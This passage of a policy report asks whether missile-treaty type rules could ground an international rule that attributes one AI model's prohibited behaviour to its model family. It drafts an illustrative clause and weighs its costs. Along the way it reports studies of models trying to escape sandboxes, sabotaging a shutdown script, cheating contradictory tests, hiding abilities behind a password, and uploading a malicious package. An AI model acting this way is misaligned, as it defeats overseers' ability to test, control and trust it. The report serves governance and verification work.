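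Shared descent is a good reason to test other versions of a model for a tendency, but it doesn't reliably indicate how often they will show it. An inspector who tested only Mythos 5 in the flag task and assumed its 82 percent rate applied to the other seven Claude models would have overestimated their 26 percent average by a factor of three. Clean results can mislead just as badly. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox, but the other seven models tried in 44 percent of runs on average.

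## Whether AI models meet the conditions behind the missile rules

The missile treaties are a precedent for a model-family rule only if AI models resemble missiles in the ways that made type rules workable. No treaty lists those conditions, but the texts and the negotiators' arguments suggest six:

1. Inspectors cannot check every item at an acceptable price.
2. An owner must test a system before relying on it, and the other side can see the tests.
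3. Items of one type are alike enough for one to stand for all.
4. Changing an item takes a long time or leaves visible traces.
5. Overcounting costs the owner a limited amount.
6. Both sides accept the rule in advance and bear it about equally.

Premise 1 is the reason to want a type rule. Premises 2 to 4 are the reasons such a rule would usually be right, and premises 5 and 6 are the reasons owners would tolerate its mistakes.

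### What writers on AI and arms control have proposed

Most writers who apply lessons from nuclear treaties to AI have borrowed the treaties' inspection methods. An early example, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), considers rules on training very large models. Baker concluded that the foreseeable difficulties of checking such rules need be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had overcome. Governments would first have to develop ways to inspect AI chips without exposing secrets, and set up a modest inspection system that they could expand later.

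Chips appeal to these writers because they are physical objects that an inspector can count. Two years later, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that governments could verify rules on computing in data centers after a few years of serious effort, but were much less optimistic about verifying detailed rules on AI in weapons. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that most of the necessary technology was years away, but that physical inspections could often substitute for it. Their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development. MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their work adds that AI abilities are still growing faster than evaluators' skill at testing them.

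Two 2026 essays from Uppsala University draw on the university's database of arms control agreements. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari recommend a new international inspectorate that would monitor computing continuously and visit sites when something looked wrong. In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues expect reporting duties to transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and training data.

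In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre come closer to the logic of the old type rules. They suggest, among other things, regulating features of AI-enabled weapons that outsiders can observe, such as size, weight and payload. That might work for a drone, but a chat service has no comparable physical features.

The firmest rejection comes from the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, call it a category error to treat AI as a weapon that inspectors can count and cap. They point out that one model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon with "no inspectable change in inventory". (A footnote discloses that an AI model, Claude 4.7, largely wrote this part of the article.)

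The observation is correct, but it also applies to a Minuteman III, since satellites could not have seen its extra warheads. Negotiators dealt with that problem by using type rules based on flight tests. The objection is therefore stronger against counting AI models than against attributing behavior to them, as long as something can serve the same purpose as the flight test.

None of these writers appears to discuss a type rule for model families. Baker mentions missile counting rules only in a footnote about how New START replaced them. Harack and colleagues, like Scher and Thiergart, want to prove that a deployed model is the one inspectors tested, which is different from extending the test result to related models. This report applies the missile rules to model families by its own reasoning.

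### Premise 1: the price of checking every item

Cold War governments could not check every missile because neither side would let the other's inspectors in often enough. AI seems to avoid this problem because a computer can do most of the testing. An inspector who ran 1,000 tasks on each of Kestrel 2's 48 configurations would need 48,000 runs. For each configuration, that would give about a 95 percent chance of seeing a tendency that appears in 3 of every 1,000 tasks. At an assumed five dollars a run, one round of testing would cost $240,000, and monthly rounds would cost less than $3 million a year. Baker puts the 2022 verification budget of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, at about $150 million.

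On these figures, nobody needs a type rule to save money on the products a developer lists. But the 48 configurations leave out what customers build. A customer can write new instructions or connect a new tool at any time, and anyone who downloads the January weights can make a derivative without the developer knowing. No inspector could list these versions, let alone test them.

Harack and colleagues suggest checking a service in use by sampling its exchanges. The operator would first commit to a complete record of them by publishing a code that would reveal any later change. The inspector would then pick exchanges at random and check them against the rules. New START's inspections followed the same order. Sampling would also cover customers' instructions, but the records would contain private and sometimes secret material, so the parties would need a way to run the checks without reading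 everything.

Staffing may be a tighter constraint than computing. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

Premise 1 therefore holds for derivatives, for most of what customers build, and for any developer whose government refuses inspections. It fails for a developer that gives inspectors access to its own products. In that case, the parties would do better to test each version than to presume that the whole family shares a behavior.

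### Premise 2: tests that the other side can see

Like missile builders, AI developers test heavily, but they run the tests inside data centers, where a rival cannot watch. Harack and colleagues note that satellite images can show the rough scale of a data center but not what its chips are computing. Spies may learn more, but a government often cannot publish what they find without exposing them, a problem the United States also faced over the 9M729. Harack and colleagues conclude that a state's own intelligence could not verify rules on AI development and use without the other side's cooperation.

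Private testing also removes the deterrent Cyrus Vance described to senators, which was that a cheater would have to trust an untested weapon. An AI developer can test a forbidden ability repeatedly, until it is fully confident in it, without outsiders seeing the tests. Even if the developer handed over the model for inspection, inspectors might not find the ability. Harack and colleagues describe a model that performs poorly unless a request contains a secret password, and they doubt that known tests would reliably expose it. For this and more ordinary reasons, they treat any test result as a lower bound on what a model can do.

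In one respect, though, a public AI model is much easier to examine than a missile. American analysts had to wait for the Soviet Union to launch an SS-18, whereas a foreign government can open an account and test a commercial model itself, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. It can choose the scenario and repeat it as often as it likes. This works only for products on sale, not for models that a developer keeps for itself or supplies to its own government. Scher and Thiergart single out AI research and hacking as uses of advanced models that outsiders may fail to detect.

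A treaty could try to make private tests visible. START I required each side to broadcast its missiles' telemetry during flight tests and, with a few exceptions each year, not to encrypt it. Harack and colleagues cite this rule as an example of treaty terms that make verification easier. American analysts could also compare the Soviet telemetry with radar tracking of the same flight. For AI, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to hand over safety test records, but outsiders don't see the tests themselves, and a developer could leave out the runs it disliked.

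In the Uppsala data, all ten clauses against interfering with national technical means and all seven bans on concealment come from treaties between two countries, so they offer little guidance for an agreement among many.

New START shows that direct inspection can replace visible tests. Baker quotes Rose Gottemoeller, the treaty's chief American negotiator, as saying that "we did not need telemetry measures to confirm compliance", because inspectors could count the warheads themselves. The treaty kept some telemetry exchanges because certain senators wanted them. Inspectors who could test an AI model directly would likewise depend less on the developer's records, although they could still miss a behavior that appears only when a password is entered.

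Premise 2 is the weakest of the six for models that a developer keeps private. It holds in a different form for public models, because the other side can run its own tests even though it cannot watch the developer's.

### Premise 3: whether one item can stand for all

Two copies of the same weights are more alike than any two missiles, because they match in every digit. An inspector can confirm the match with a *cryptographic fingerprint*, or hash, which is a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Identical weights always produce the same string, and changing a single number among billions produces a different one. Nobody can work backward from the string to the weights, so a developer can disclose the string without revealing the weights.

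Scher and Thiergart explain how inspectors could use this to link a test to a deployment:

1. The inspectors test the model inside a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved.
2. The chip calculates a fingerprint of the weights and of the code that runs them, and signs it with a secret key stored in the hardware.
3. The chips that serve customers later do the same with the model they are running.
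4. If the fingerprints match and the signatures are genuine, the public is using the model that the inspectors tested.

The method depends on the chips keeping their key secret, because a government that extracted it could sign false fingerprints. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that existing chips would withstand a determined state, and estimated that a usable system was one to four years away. Harack and colleagues outline a second check for cases where the key has leaked. The inspector would send an unpredictable problem that a chip could solve only with the declared model in its memory, and would require an answer within about 50 milliseconds. A chip running a different model would miss the deadline, because loading the declared one takes seconds. Nobody has yet designed a suitable problem.

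Even a perfect fingerprint shows only whether two models are identical, so it can establish that a model is the one that misbehaved but not that another belongs to the same family, as a type rule requires. SALT II's five percent rule, by contrast, measured how close two missiles were. The fingerprints of the January and May versions of Kestrel 2 would look as different as those of two unrelated models, and even rounding a model's weights to save memory would change its fingerprint.

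As a partial answer, Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-proof record of every change to a model, because developers often alter a model between showing it to outside testers and releasing it. Such a record could show that one model is a derivative of another "with only a small number of changes". It would establish a model's descent better than a product name does. It would be a less reliable guide to behavior, since brief training on insecure code was enough to change how models answered unrelated questions.

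A fingerprint of a model's weights doesn't cover its instructions or tools. The model behind Grok's account on X would presumably have had the same fingerprint before and after the July 2025 update that led to its antisemitic posts. Harack and colleagues propose that operators declare more than the weights, including the hardware, the permitted topics and the limits on different users, and they think automated checks could examine instructions without revealing them. But they describe agents and systems with outside tools as an underexplored problem. A tool can also change while everything on the declared hardware stays the same, for example when a website's owner rewrites the site.

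Sometimes even the full exchange with the user is not enough to tell whether the user means harm. Harack and colleagues point out that a request to find flaws in a piece of software might come from a security tester or a criminal, and the model's answer could be the same in both cases.

One item can therefore represent all the others when they have the same weights and setting. Across versions, the Claude results support premise 3 much better for hacking ability than for tendencies.

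### Premise 4: how fast an item can change

A country that reduced the number of warheads on its missiles under START I usually had to destroy the old re-entry vehicle platforms and fit new ones. An AI operator can rewrite a model's instructions in minutes with no outward sign. Retraining takes longer, but Harack and colleagues note that small changes need little computing power, and they consider such training nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread.

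This changeability undermines a type rule for tendencies but supports one for capabilities. Dodge and Hochberg recount an experiment that illustrates both points. In 2025 the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model the chance to sabotage a script meant to shut it down. The model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown, it did so in 7 of 100.

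Both sets of runs show that o3 could disable the script. Anyone able to delete one line of instructions could switch it from the second setup to the first, so the line is no reason to exempt a deployment from a rule on that capability. The easier such a change is, the more configurations share the capability. START I's conditions on downloading rested on the same reasoning, since a country that could easily restore warheads had not really removed them.

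The same line of instructions cut the tendency's rate by a factor of eleven, so 79 percent would be far too high an estimate for a deployment that included the line, or for the original deployment once its operator added it. When a change is easier to make, a measured rate describes fewer configurations and goes out of date sooner.

A rule that counted everything a model could be made to do would cover the whole industry, because enough training could give almost any model almost any ability. Drafters would have to limit the modifications that count, for instance to changes in instructions and a fixed amount of further training. Within that limit, a developer should have to show that a safeguard is hard to remove before receiving an exemption for it.

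Harack and colleagues discuss two ways to make models harder to change. A developer could keep all copies of the weights in a few secured places, where inspectors could track every modification. Or researchers might learn to build models that cost about as much to retrain as to train from scratch. Early experiments with the second idea have had some success. But users of such models could not train out a hazard they discovered, and inspectors could not use further training to reveal hidden abilities.

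The definition of a type would also become outdated quickly. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months. SALT II was signed four years and seven months after the Vladivostok meeting. If an AI treaty took as long to negotiate, between two and nine cycles would pass before it was signed.

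### Premise 5: what a mistake costs

Whether a mistaken attribution is acceptable depends on how much damage it does as well as how often it happens. Let *p* be the chance that an untested model in the same family shares the prohibited behavior, *C* the loss from withdrawing the model wrongly, and *H* the harm from wrongly leaving it in use. Withdrawing the model is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). The chance must exceed 10 percent if the harm is nine times the loss, and 50 percent if the two are equal.

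*C* was small under SALT II because both sides were below its MIRV ceilings. A ban on a model family could remove a company's main product and disrupt the hospitals, banks and software firms that had built on it. The parties would then need much stronger evidence that the other models in the family shared the behavior.

The strength of the evidence depends on the rule's threshold. In Anthropic's flag task, the presumption that the other seven Claude models were like Mythos 5 would have been right under a ban on any severely harmful act, but wrong for all seven under a threshold of 50 percent of runs. A developer would have good reason to resist the second rule, however serious the harm.

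Software does have an advantage over missiles here, because its owner can restore it after a suspension. The Soviet Union could not recover the SS-23s it destroyed, but the American controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days. If a suspension ended as soon as a model passed an agreed test, the harm from a mistaken one would be roughly the revenue and work lost during it.

That does not help with published weights, because a developer can stop offering a model for download but cannot recall copies that other people already have. A ban would burden law-abiding users, while the people it was meant to stop could keep using the model. Premise 5 can hold for a temporary measure against a model that its developer still controls, but not for a permanent ban on a whole family.

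### Premise 6: whether both sides would accept the rule

Wan and colleagues scored 31 arms control agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. START I scored highest at 59, followed by New START at 57 and the INF Treaty at 54, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. They attribute the high scores to the danger of the weapons and to political symmetry, since Washington and Moscow had equal reason and ability to demand rigorous checks. The scores depend on weights they chose, and the top three treaties were all between the same two powers, so the effect of symmetry can't be separated from the simpler advantage of having only two parties. But symmetry is a plausible explanation for type rules too, because Moscow accepted an overcount at Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in a treaty that also imposed overcounts on Washington.

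Dodge and Hochberg expect no such balance over AI. They argue that American courts and agencies would enforce a treaty at home while China's leaders would make sure Chinese developers ignored it, and that a country that is behind gains whenever everyone has to slow down. Their evidence is mainly historical, from German rearmament after Versailles and Soviet violations. Baker reads the nuclear record more favorably. Under the three treaties with extensive inspections, the only allegation of a serious secret violation concerned the 9M729, and neither side is widely thought to have kept forces far above the limits. However, that record offers only limited support for a type rule on AI, because the parties would need the rule most where they had no inspections.

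The definition of a family could also shift the burden from one country to another. Dodge and Hochberg say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its models on the outputs of Western ones. If a rule counted models trained this way as part of the same family, a violation by an American model could count against a Chinese one whose maker had done nothing wrong. China would have little reason to accept such a rule, and DeepSeek would have a strong incentive to deny the connection. The connection would also be hard to prove, since Harack and colleagues think that tracing such data would probably require tracking everything that all large models produce. A rule that covered only models made by further training another model's weights would avoid this problem, but it would mainly affect developers that publish their weights.

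During negotiations on the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased those fears by volunteering their own commercial plants for inspection. Baker describes this move as reportedly critical. The leading AI powers could similarly apply a family rule to their own companies first.

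Parties to an AI agreement would still face violations that nobody intended. Lamberth and Scharre argue that governments find it harder to keep a rule they might break by accident. Their example is the bombing of cities in the Second World War. Britain and Germany held back at first, but in August 1940 German bombers flew off course and hit central London, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and the restraint collapsed. A government that flies a missile past an agreed range has usually decided to do so, whereas Anthropic did not decide that Mythos 5 should upload a malicious package to PyPI. A rule that condemned a whole model family for such an act would need both sides to accept that it was an accident.

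## A model-family rule drafted and applied to an example

None of the six premises behind the missile rules holds for every AI model and every behavior, so a workable rule would have to be narrower than SALT II's. The clause below, which no government has proposed, illustrates what such a rule might say.

> 1. A model family is a base model and every model that anyone makes by further training its weights. Further training by another developer starts a new family if it uses more than one-third of the computing that went into the original.
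> 2. A deployment shows a prohibited tendency if it commits the act once in use, or exceeds the agreed rate in a test that others can repeat. It shows a prohibited capability if it succeeds once. The developer's own tests count.
> 3. When one deployment shows a tendency or capability, the parties shall presume that every deployment of the same version has it. If it is a capability, they shall also presume that later versions in the family have it. The developer shall test all other versions within 20 working days.
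> 4. A deployment is exempt if its developer proves that a specific difference prevents the behavior, and that nobody can remove the difference without the inspectors' knowledge.
> 5. Inspectors shall clear a retrained version if it passes their tests with its safeguards off, both as delivered and after a fixed amount of further training. If they have not begun testing within 20 days, the developer may deploy it in the meantime.
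> 6. A technical panel shall decide disputes by majority vote. The presumption stands until the panel decides.
> 7. The parties may respond with a notice to customers, removal of the tools that the behavior requires, or suspension until clearance. If the developer reports its own finding within 15 days, they may suspend only the deployment that produced it.
> 8. A finding against a derivative does not apply to the model it came from. Whoever offers a derivative to the public is responsible for it.

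### Which models belong to the family

The clause defines a family by descent because a company can easily rename a product. In March 2026, users of the coding tool Cursor noticed references to Kimi, a Chinese model family, in Cursor's new model, Composer 2. Cursor's maker then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026). If the clause defined families by name, a finding against Kimi K2.5 would not apply to Composer 2.

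It is less clear that such a finding should have applied to Composer 2. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes long further training on code, followed by reinforcement learning. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute used to train the finished model came from the Kimi base, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base had.

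The one-third threshold comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission reads the EU's AI Act. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's legal duties if the modification used more than a third of the computing used to train the original. By Robinson's figures, Composer 2 used nine times the threshold amount, so it would start a new family under paragraph 1.

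The Commission is stricter with the original developer. It counts everything the developer does after the large pre-training run as work on the same model, whether before or after release. The clause also follows the Commission here, because a developer could otherwise escape a finding by retraining the model.

Any such boundary is partly arbitrary. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (2025), a study by Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues for the Commission's research service, concludes that there is "no objective and meaningful choice" of the point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A regulator could test both models and compare their behavior or, more quickly and cheaply, estimate the change from the amount and kind of retraining. The study leaves the threshold to policymakers.

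When the retraining is small, the amount of computing it used is a poor guide to how the model behaves, as the experiments with insecure code showed. This is acceptable because paragraph 1 only determines which models fall under suspicion, and a model that behaves differently can still be excluded under paragraph 4 or 5. The threshold would probably cause disputes like those over SALT II's five percent rule, because outsiders would have to rely on the developers for both computing figures.

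The clause leaves out models trained only on another model's answers. New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most advanced models, originally covered any model derived from one of them by *knowledge distillation*, or training on its outputs. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment in March 2026 removed that part. Leaving these models out spares companies like DeepSeek from being held responsible for an American model's behavior, but it also gives developers a way around the rule, since a model trained on another's outputs can learn its visible behaviors.

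### What a finding against one version proves about the next

Paragraph 2 counts the developer's own tests because most of the evidence comes from them. The parties would otherwise have to wait for accidents, or for outsiders to find the behavior in products already on sale.

Paragraph 3 treats capabilities and tendencies differently because, in the Claude results, hacking ability passed to later versions far more reliably than the willingness to misuse it. A larger experiment also suggests caution about tendencies. Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, gave 44 versions from six families the same 60 programming assignments, each with an automatic test that contradicted the written instructions, so a model could pass the test only by cheating. The models cheated in 64 percent of attempts.

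Family membership explained about 31 percent of the variation in cheating rates between versions, but it was not much use for prediction. When the researchers predicted a version's cheating rate from the average of the other versions in its family, they were off by 23.5 percentage points on average. When they used the average of all the other versions, they were off by 26.8 points.

Their results also allow a rough test of a rule that presumes that if one version exceeds a limit, the next will too. Suppose the limit is cheating in half of the attempts. The sample includes successors to 31 versions that were over this limit, and 26 of those successors were over it too. The presumption was right this often mostly because the overall rate was high, with 28 of all 38 successors over the limit.

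The five errors all concerned versions released from July 2026 onward, when several developers' models began to cheat much less. The presumption would have been right in all 18 cases before then and in 8 of 13 afterward. It would have wrongly attributed the tendency to Claude Opus 5, which cheated once in 60 attempts, whereas its predecessor had cheated in 80 percent of its attempts, and to GPT-6.1 Sol, which never cheated. A presumption about tendencies fails when a developer has fixed the problem, so paragraph 3 requires the developer to test the other versions but does not presume that they have the tendency.

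European rules already let developers rely on one model's good results when assessing another. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, allows a developer to skip parts of the risk assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has passed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must know of no difference that would. If the older model stops qualifying as a reference model, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full assessment. Six months is a long time in this industry, where six of the ten Claude versions that Ozer and colleagues tested came out between May and October 2026. The 20 working days in paragraph 3 match the time the Code considers adequate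 for evaluating most risks.

### Exemptions and repairs

Paragraph 4 works like START I's exception for bombers that visibly lacked cruise missiles. The developer has to point to a difference and prove that it matters. If Heron, an invented model, copies its weights through a web connection, the developer has a good case for exempting a deployment with no network access. The case is weaker for a deployment that only scored well on a test, since Scher and Thiergart judge that current evaluations cannot assess a model's tendencies. The hardware-signed fingerprints they propose would prove only that the deployment runs the model that the inspectors tested.

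The European Commission presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations have the most advanced capabilities unless the provider presents substantial evidence that they do not. A provider cannot rebut this presumption by arguing that safeguards make the model safe. But classification in Europe brings duties to assess and reduce risk. A suspension is a much heavier burden, so the clause gives a developer credit for a safeguard if inspectors would know when someone removed it.

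A repaired model is a new version with different weights, and paragraph 5 covers the risk that the repair is superficial. Inspectors test the model without its safeguards, then train it a little further and test it again. If a few hours of ordinary retraining bring the behavior back, customers could undo the repair by accident. START I set a comparable requirement for converted missile launchers, which "shall not be capable" of launching the previous type of missile. Even if the model passes the second test, someone else's training might revive the behavior, since the test shows only that the inspectors' training did not.

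The 20-day limit protects developers from slow inspectors. Equipo Nizkor's *START I* contains a similar provision for converted bombers, which changed category once the other side had inspected them or 20 days had passed without an inspection. The limit is riskier for AI, because an understaffed inspectorate could let a bad repair through by failing to inspect it in time.

Clearance should cover only the weights the inspectors tested. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced models, applies a similar principle to disclosure. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Legislature, a developer must publish a new transparency report before deploying a "substantially modified version" of an existing model.

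### Disputes and consequences

The commissions that oversaw the START treaties met in private and could resolve a dispute only by consensus, which gave each side a veto. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares them with stronger bodies. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a 35-member board that can refer a violation to the UN Security Council. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country can request an inspection of another with as little as 12 hours' notice, and the other cannot refuse. By contrast, when the United States accused Russia of noncompliance in January 2023, the New START commission had not met since October 2021.

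Paragraph 6 gives the decision to a panel that votes, and keeps the presumption in force while the panel deliberates so that a developer gains nothing by delay. The Commission likewise holds providers to their duties while it considers their objections. But a panel for two countries would need neutral members to reach a majority, and the US government has already objected to global governance of AI. If the panel never met, the presumption would become permanent. The parties could avoid this by letting suspensions lapse after, say, 90 days unless the panel renewed them.

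The three consequences in paragraph 7 correspond to different strengths of evidence. A notice would suit versions that are only under suspicion. Removing tools would suit a behavior that needs them, such as copying weights over a network. The parties would suspend a version only if there was a finding against it and no lesser measure could contain it.

### Forty deployments of one family

Suppose the Heron family has four versions and its developer sells ten deployments of each. One deployment of Heron 2 shows the prohibited behavior. Eight deployments of Heron 2 and three of Heron 3 would show it, but nobody knows this yet. The parties could suspend only the deployment that misbehaved, every deployment of Heron 2, or the whole family. In the last column, *C* is the cost of one wrongful suspension and *H* is the harm from one missed deployment.

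| Rule | Suspended | Wrongly suspended | Missed | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment rule | 1 | 0 | 10 | 10*H* |
| Version rule | 10 | 2 | 3 | 2*C* + 3*H* |
| Family rule | 40 | 29 | 0 | 29*C* |

The version rule has the lowest total loss when *H* is between two-sevenths of *C* and nine times *C*. Below that range, the deployment rule is best because 10*H* is less than 2*C* + 3*H*. Above it, the family rule is best because 29*C* is less than 2*C* + 3*H*.

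If each wrongful suspension costs $1 million, the totals are:

| Harm of one miss | Deployment rule | Version rule | Family rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1 million | $2.3 million | $29 million |
| $1 million | $10 million | $5 million | $29 million |
| $20 million | $200 million | $62 million | $29 million |

The family rule is justified only at such a high level of harm because it suspends 30 more deployments than the version rule, and only three of those would show the behavior. The parties would therefore suspend nine harmless deployments for every dangerous one. If Heron 3 had been as harmless as Heron 1 and Heron 4, all 30 additional suspensions would have been mistakes, and no level of harm would have justified them.

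These totals treat every miss as a separate loss, which is wrong for some red lines. Once one copy of a model's weights has reached a criminal's server, a second copy may add little harm, so the relevant figure is the chance that at least one missed deployment sends a copy there. If each has a 1 percent chance of doing so before somebody stops it, the probability is 9.6 percent with the ten misses of the deployment rule and 3 percent with the three misses of the version rule. If each has a 50 percent chance, the figures are 99.9 and 87.5 percent, and the version rule adds very little safety. If the model is likely to cause a single irreversible disaster, the parties have good reason to suspend the whole family or to find the dangerous deployments very quickly.

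The illustrative clause would require suspending Heron 2 and testing the rest. If the behavior is a tendency and the tests work, they would identify the three dangerous deployments of Heron 3 within 20 working days. Meanwhile, the developer can seek exemptions for the two harmless deployments of Heron 2. Faster testing makes choosing the wrong rule less harmful, but it leaves the nine-to-one threshold unchanged because it reduces the harm from every kind of mistake in the same proportion.

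Testing can be cheap. Ozer and colleagues paid $121.99 for 2,220 attempts, or about 5.5 cents each. At that price, running 60 tasks on each of the 30 other Heron deployments would cost about $100. Realistic tests of an agent with web access would cost far more.

### How developers would respond

Developers would adapt to the rule, and some of the changes they might make would leave their models more dangerous. The most obvious adaptation is to rename a product. Defining families by descent removes the benefit of renaming if inspectors can establish descent. Cursor's users recognized Kimi K2.5 because references to it remained in the product, but a company trying to evade a treaty would remove them more carefully. The parties could require developers to register each base model and keep a record of further training, but a dishonest developer could leave a model off the register.

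A developer could also avoid reporting a behavior by not testing for it. The remedy is to require a minimum amount of testing, some of it done by outsiders. The EU's Code of Practice, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, asks developers to use independent evaluators and give them access to the model version with the fewest safeguards. It waives the independent evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models and for developers who look for qualified evaluators and find none. Developers will also train their models to pass any fixed list of tests. Inspectors could keep some scenarios secret, although a scenario becomes less useful each time they run it on a developer's computers.

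Concealment is a greater danger, and a harsh rule can encourage it. Suppose Heron's developer discovers the behavior privately and loses one unit of revenue for each suspended deployment. Under a family rule with no leniency, reporting the behavior is certain to cost 40 units. Hiding it costs 40 units only if somebody finds out, so a developer that cares only about revenue will always hide it.

Paragraph 7 reverses this by offering leniency for prompt reports. If the developer loses one deployment by reporting a problem, but all ten deployments of Heron 2 when someone else exposes it, reporting is better whenever the chance of exposure is above 10 percent. If the developer would lose the whole family upon exposure, reporting would be better at any chance above 2.5 percent. A severe family rule may therefore be more useful as a penalty for concealment than as a response to the behavior.

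Existing laws require some reports and limit the consequences of making them. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Reportable incidents include a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. California also exempts the reports from its public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025), so a company can tell the state without immediately telling its competitors. The EU's Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out.

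Leniency also has drawbacks. If the parties suspend only the deployment that the developer reported, they are in effect applying the deployment rule, with its ten misses, until the tests are done. Removing network access from the other Heron deployments would reduce the danger in the meantime, but it would also make some of them useless. A developer that learns a journalist is about to publish the finding could report it a day earlier and claim credit for coming forward. The panel could ask when the company first saw the result, but only the company's own records would show the date.

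Fourth, the developer gains less from having made Heron 4 safe if the parties would suspend it along with Heron 2. Overcounting under START I similarly gave owners less reason to leave warheads off their missiles. A developer might also withdraw its safest model first if that model earned the least.

Individual clearance restores the reward for safety, because a developer that can prove Heron 4 is safe can keep selling it. But inspectors would test Heron 4 only in the situations they had thought of, and the developer would have less reason to make it safe in others. Spot checks of products in use would help, but they would somewhat reduce customers' privacy.

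### When anyone can download the weights

The clause can bind a developer that runs its own models. If Heron's developer released the weights, nobody could recall them, so the parties would have to bind people other than the developer.

They could start with licenses. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) compares what happens when a user breaks the rules for several well-known models. Meta's Llama 4 license allows for termination, while the terms for Gemma, DeepSeek and Stable Diffusion let their developers restrict use. Alibaba's Qwen has a usage policy that includes warnings and removals, but its model cards, the documents that accompany the weights, don't mention the policy.

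A treaty could require every license to oblige users to stop using a version after a formal notice. This might fit the EU's exemptions for open-source models, since the European Commission accepts proportionate safety restrictions on uses that pose a significant risk. But the Commission also expects users to be free to release their derivatives under different terms, so the duty could disappear after one or two generations of derivatives. Even where the duty remained, it would restrain only people who fear a lawsuit.

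Companies that host models are easier to reach, because governments know where to find the large ones. Ozer and colleagues ran all 44 versions through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models. Two others on their original list, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 Max, had dropped out of its catalogue before the study began. A host can remove a model for all its customers. Suspension by hosts would stop most casual use and most commercial products, but it would not stop a group with its own computers or a host in a country outside the treaty.

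Paragraph 8 makes whoever offers a derivative responsible for it, however little retraining was involved. The Commission's threshold, a third of the original computing, leaves a gap because the Commission expects few current modifications to reach it. A small company that retrains Heron over a weekend would not become the retrained model's provider in Europe, even if the retraining made the model dangerous. Under paragraph 8, that company would have to test the derivative and withdraw it if necessary. Many such companies lack the staff for serious testing, so the parties might need to supply standard tests that these companies could run cheaply.

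Under the same paragraph, a finding against a derivative does not count against the original. Otherwise, a competitor could download Heron, train it on harmful examples, publish the result and get the whole family suspended. Anthropic's reward-hacking variant of Opus 4.8 showed that such training can work. A derivative's misbehavior could still be a good reason to test the original, especially if the retraining was slight and the data looked harmless.

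Findings would still pass from the original model to its derivatives, often across borders. VentureBeat observed that the most capable and freely licensed open models come disproportionately from Chinese laboratories, and Cursor is one of many companies with reason to build on them. A finding against a Chinese base model could therefore suspend American products built on it with only light retraining. American companies might object to that as strongly as Chinese companies would object to being held responsible for an American model.

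The parties have most control before publication. They could require a developer to test the weights after further training, as in paragraph 5, and forbid it to publish any version while a presumption applies. This would prevent the release of a model known to be dangerous. But if somebody discovers the behavior a month after publication, when the weights are on thousands of machines, the parties could not carry out a suspension. They could still warn users, press the hosts to remove the model and hold the developer's next release to a stricter test.
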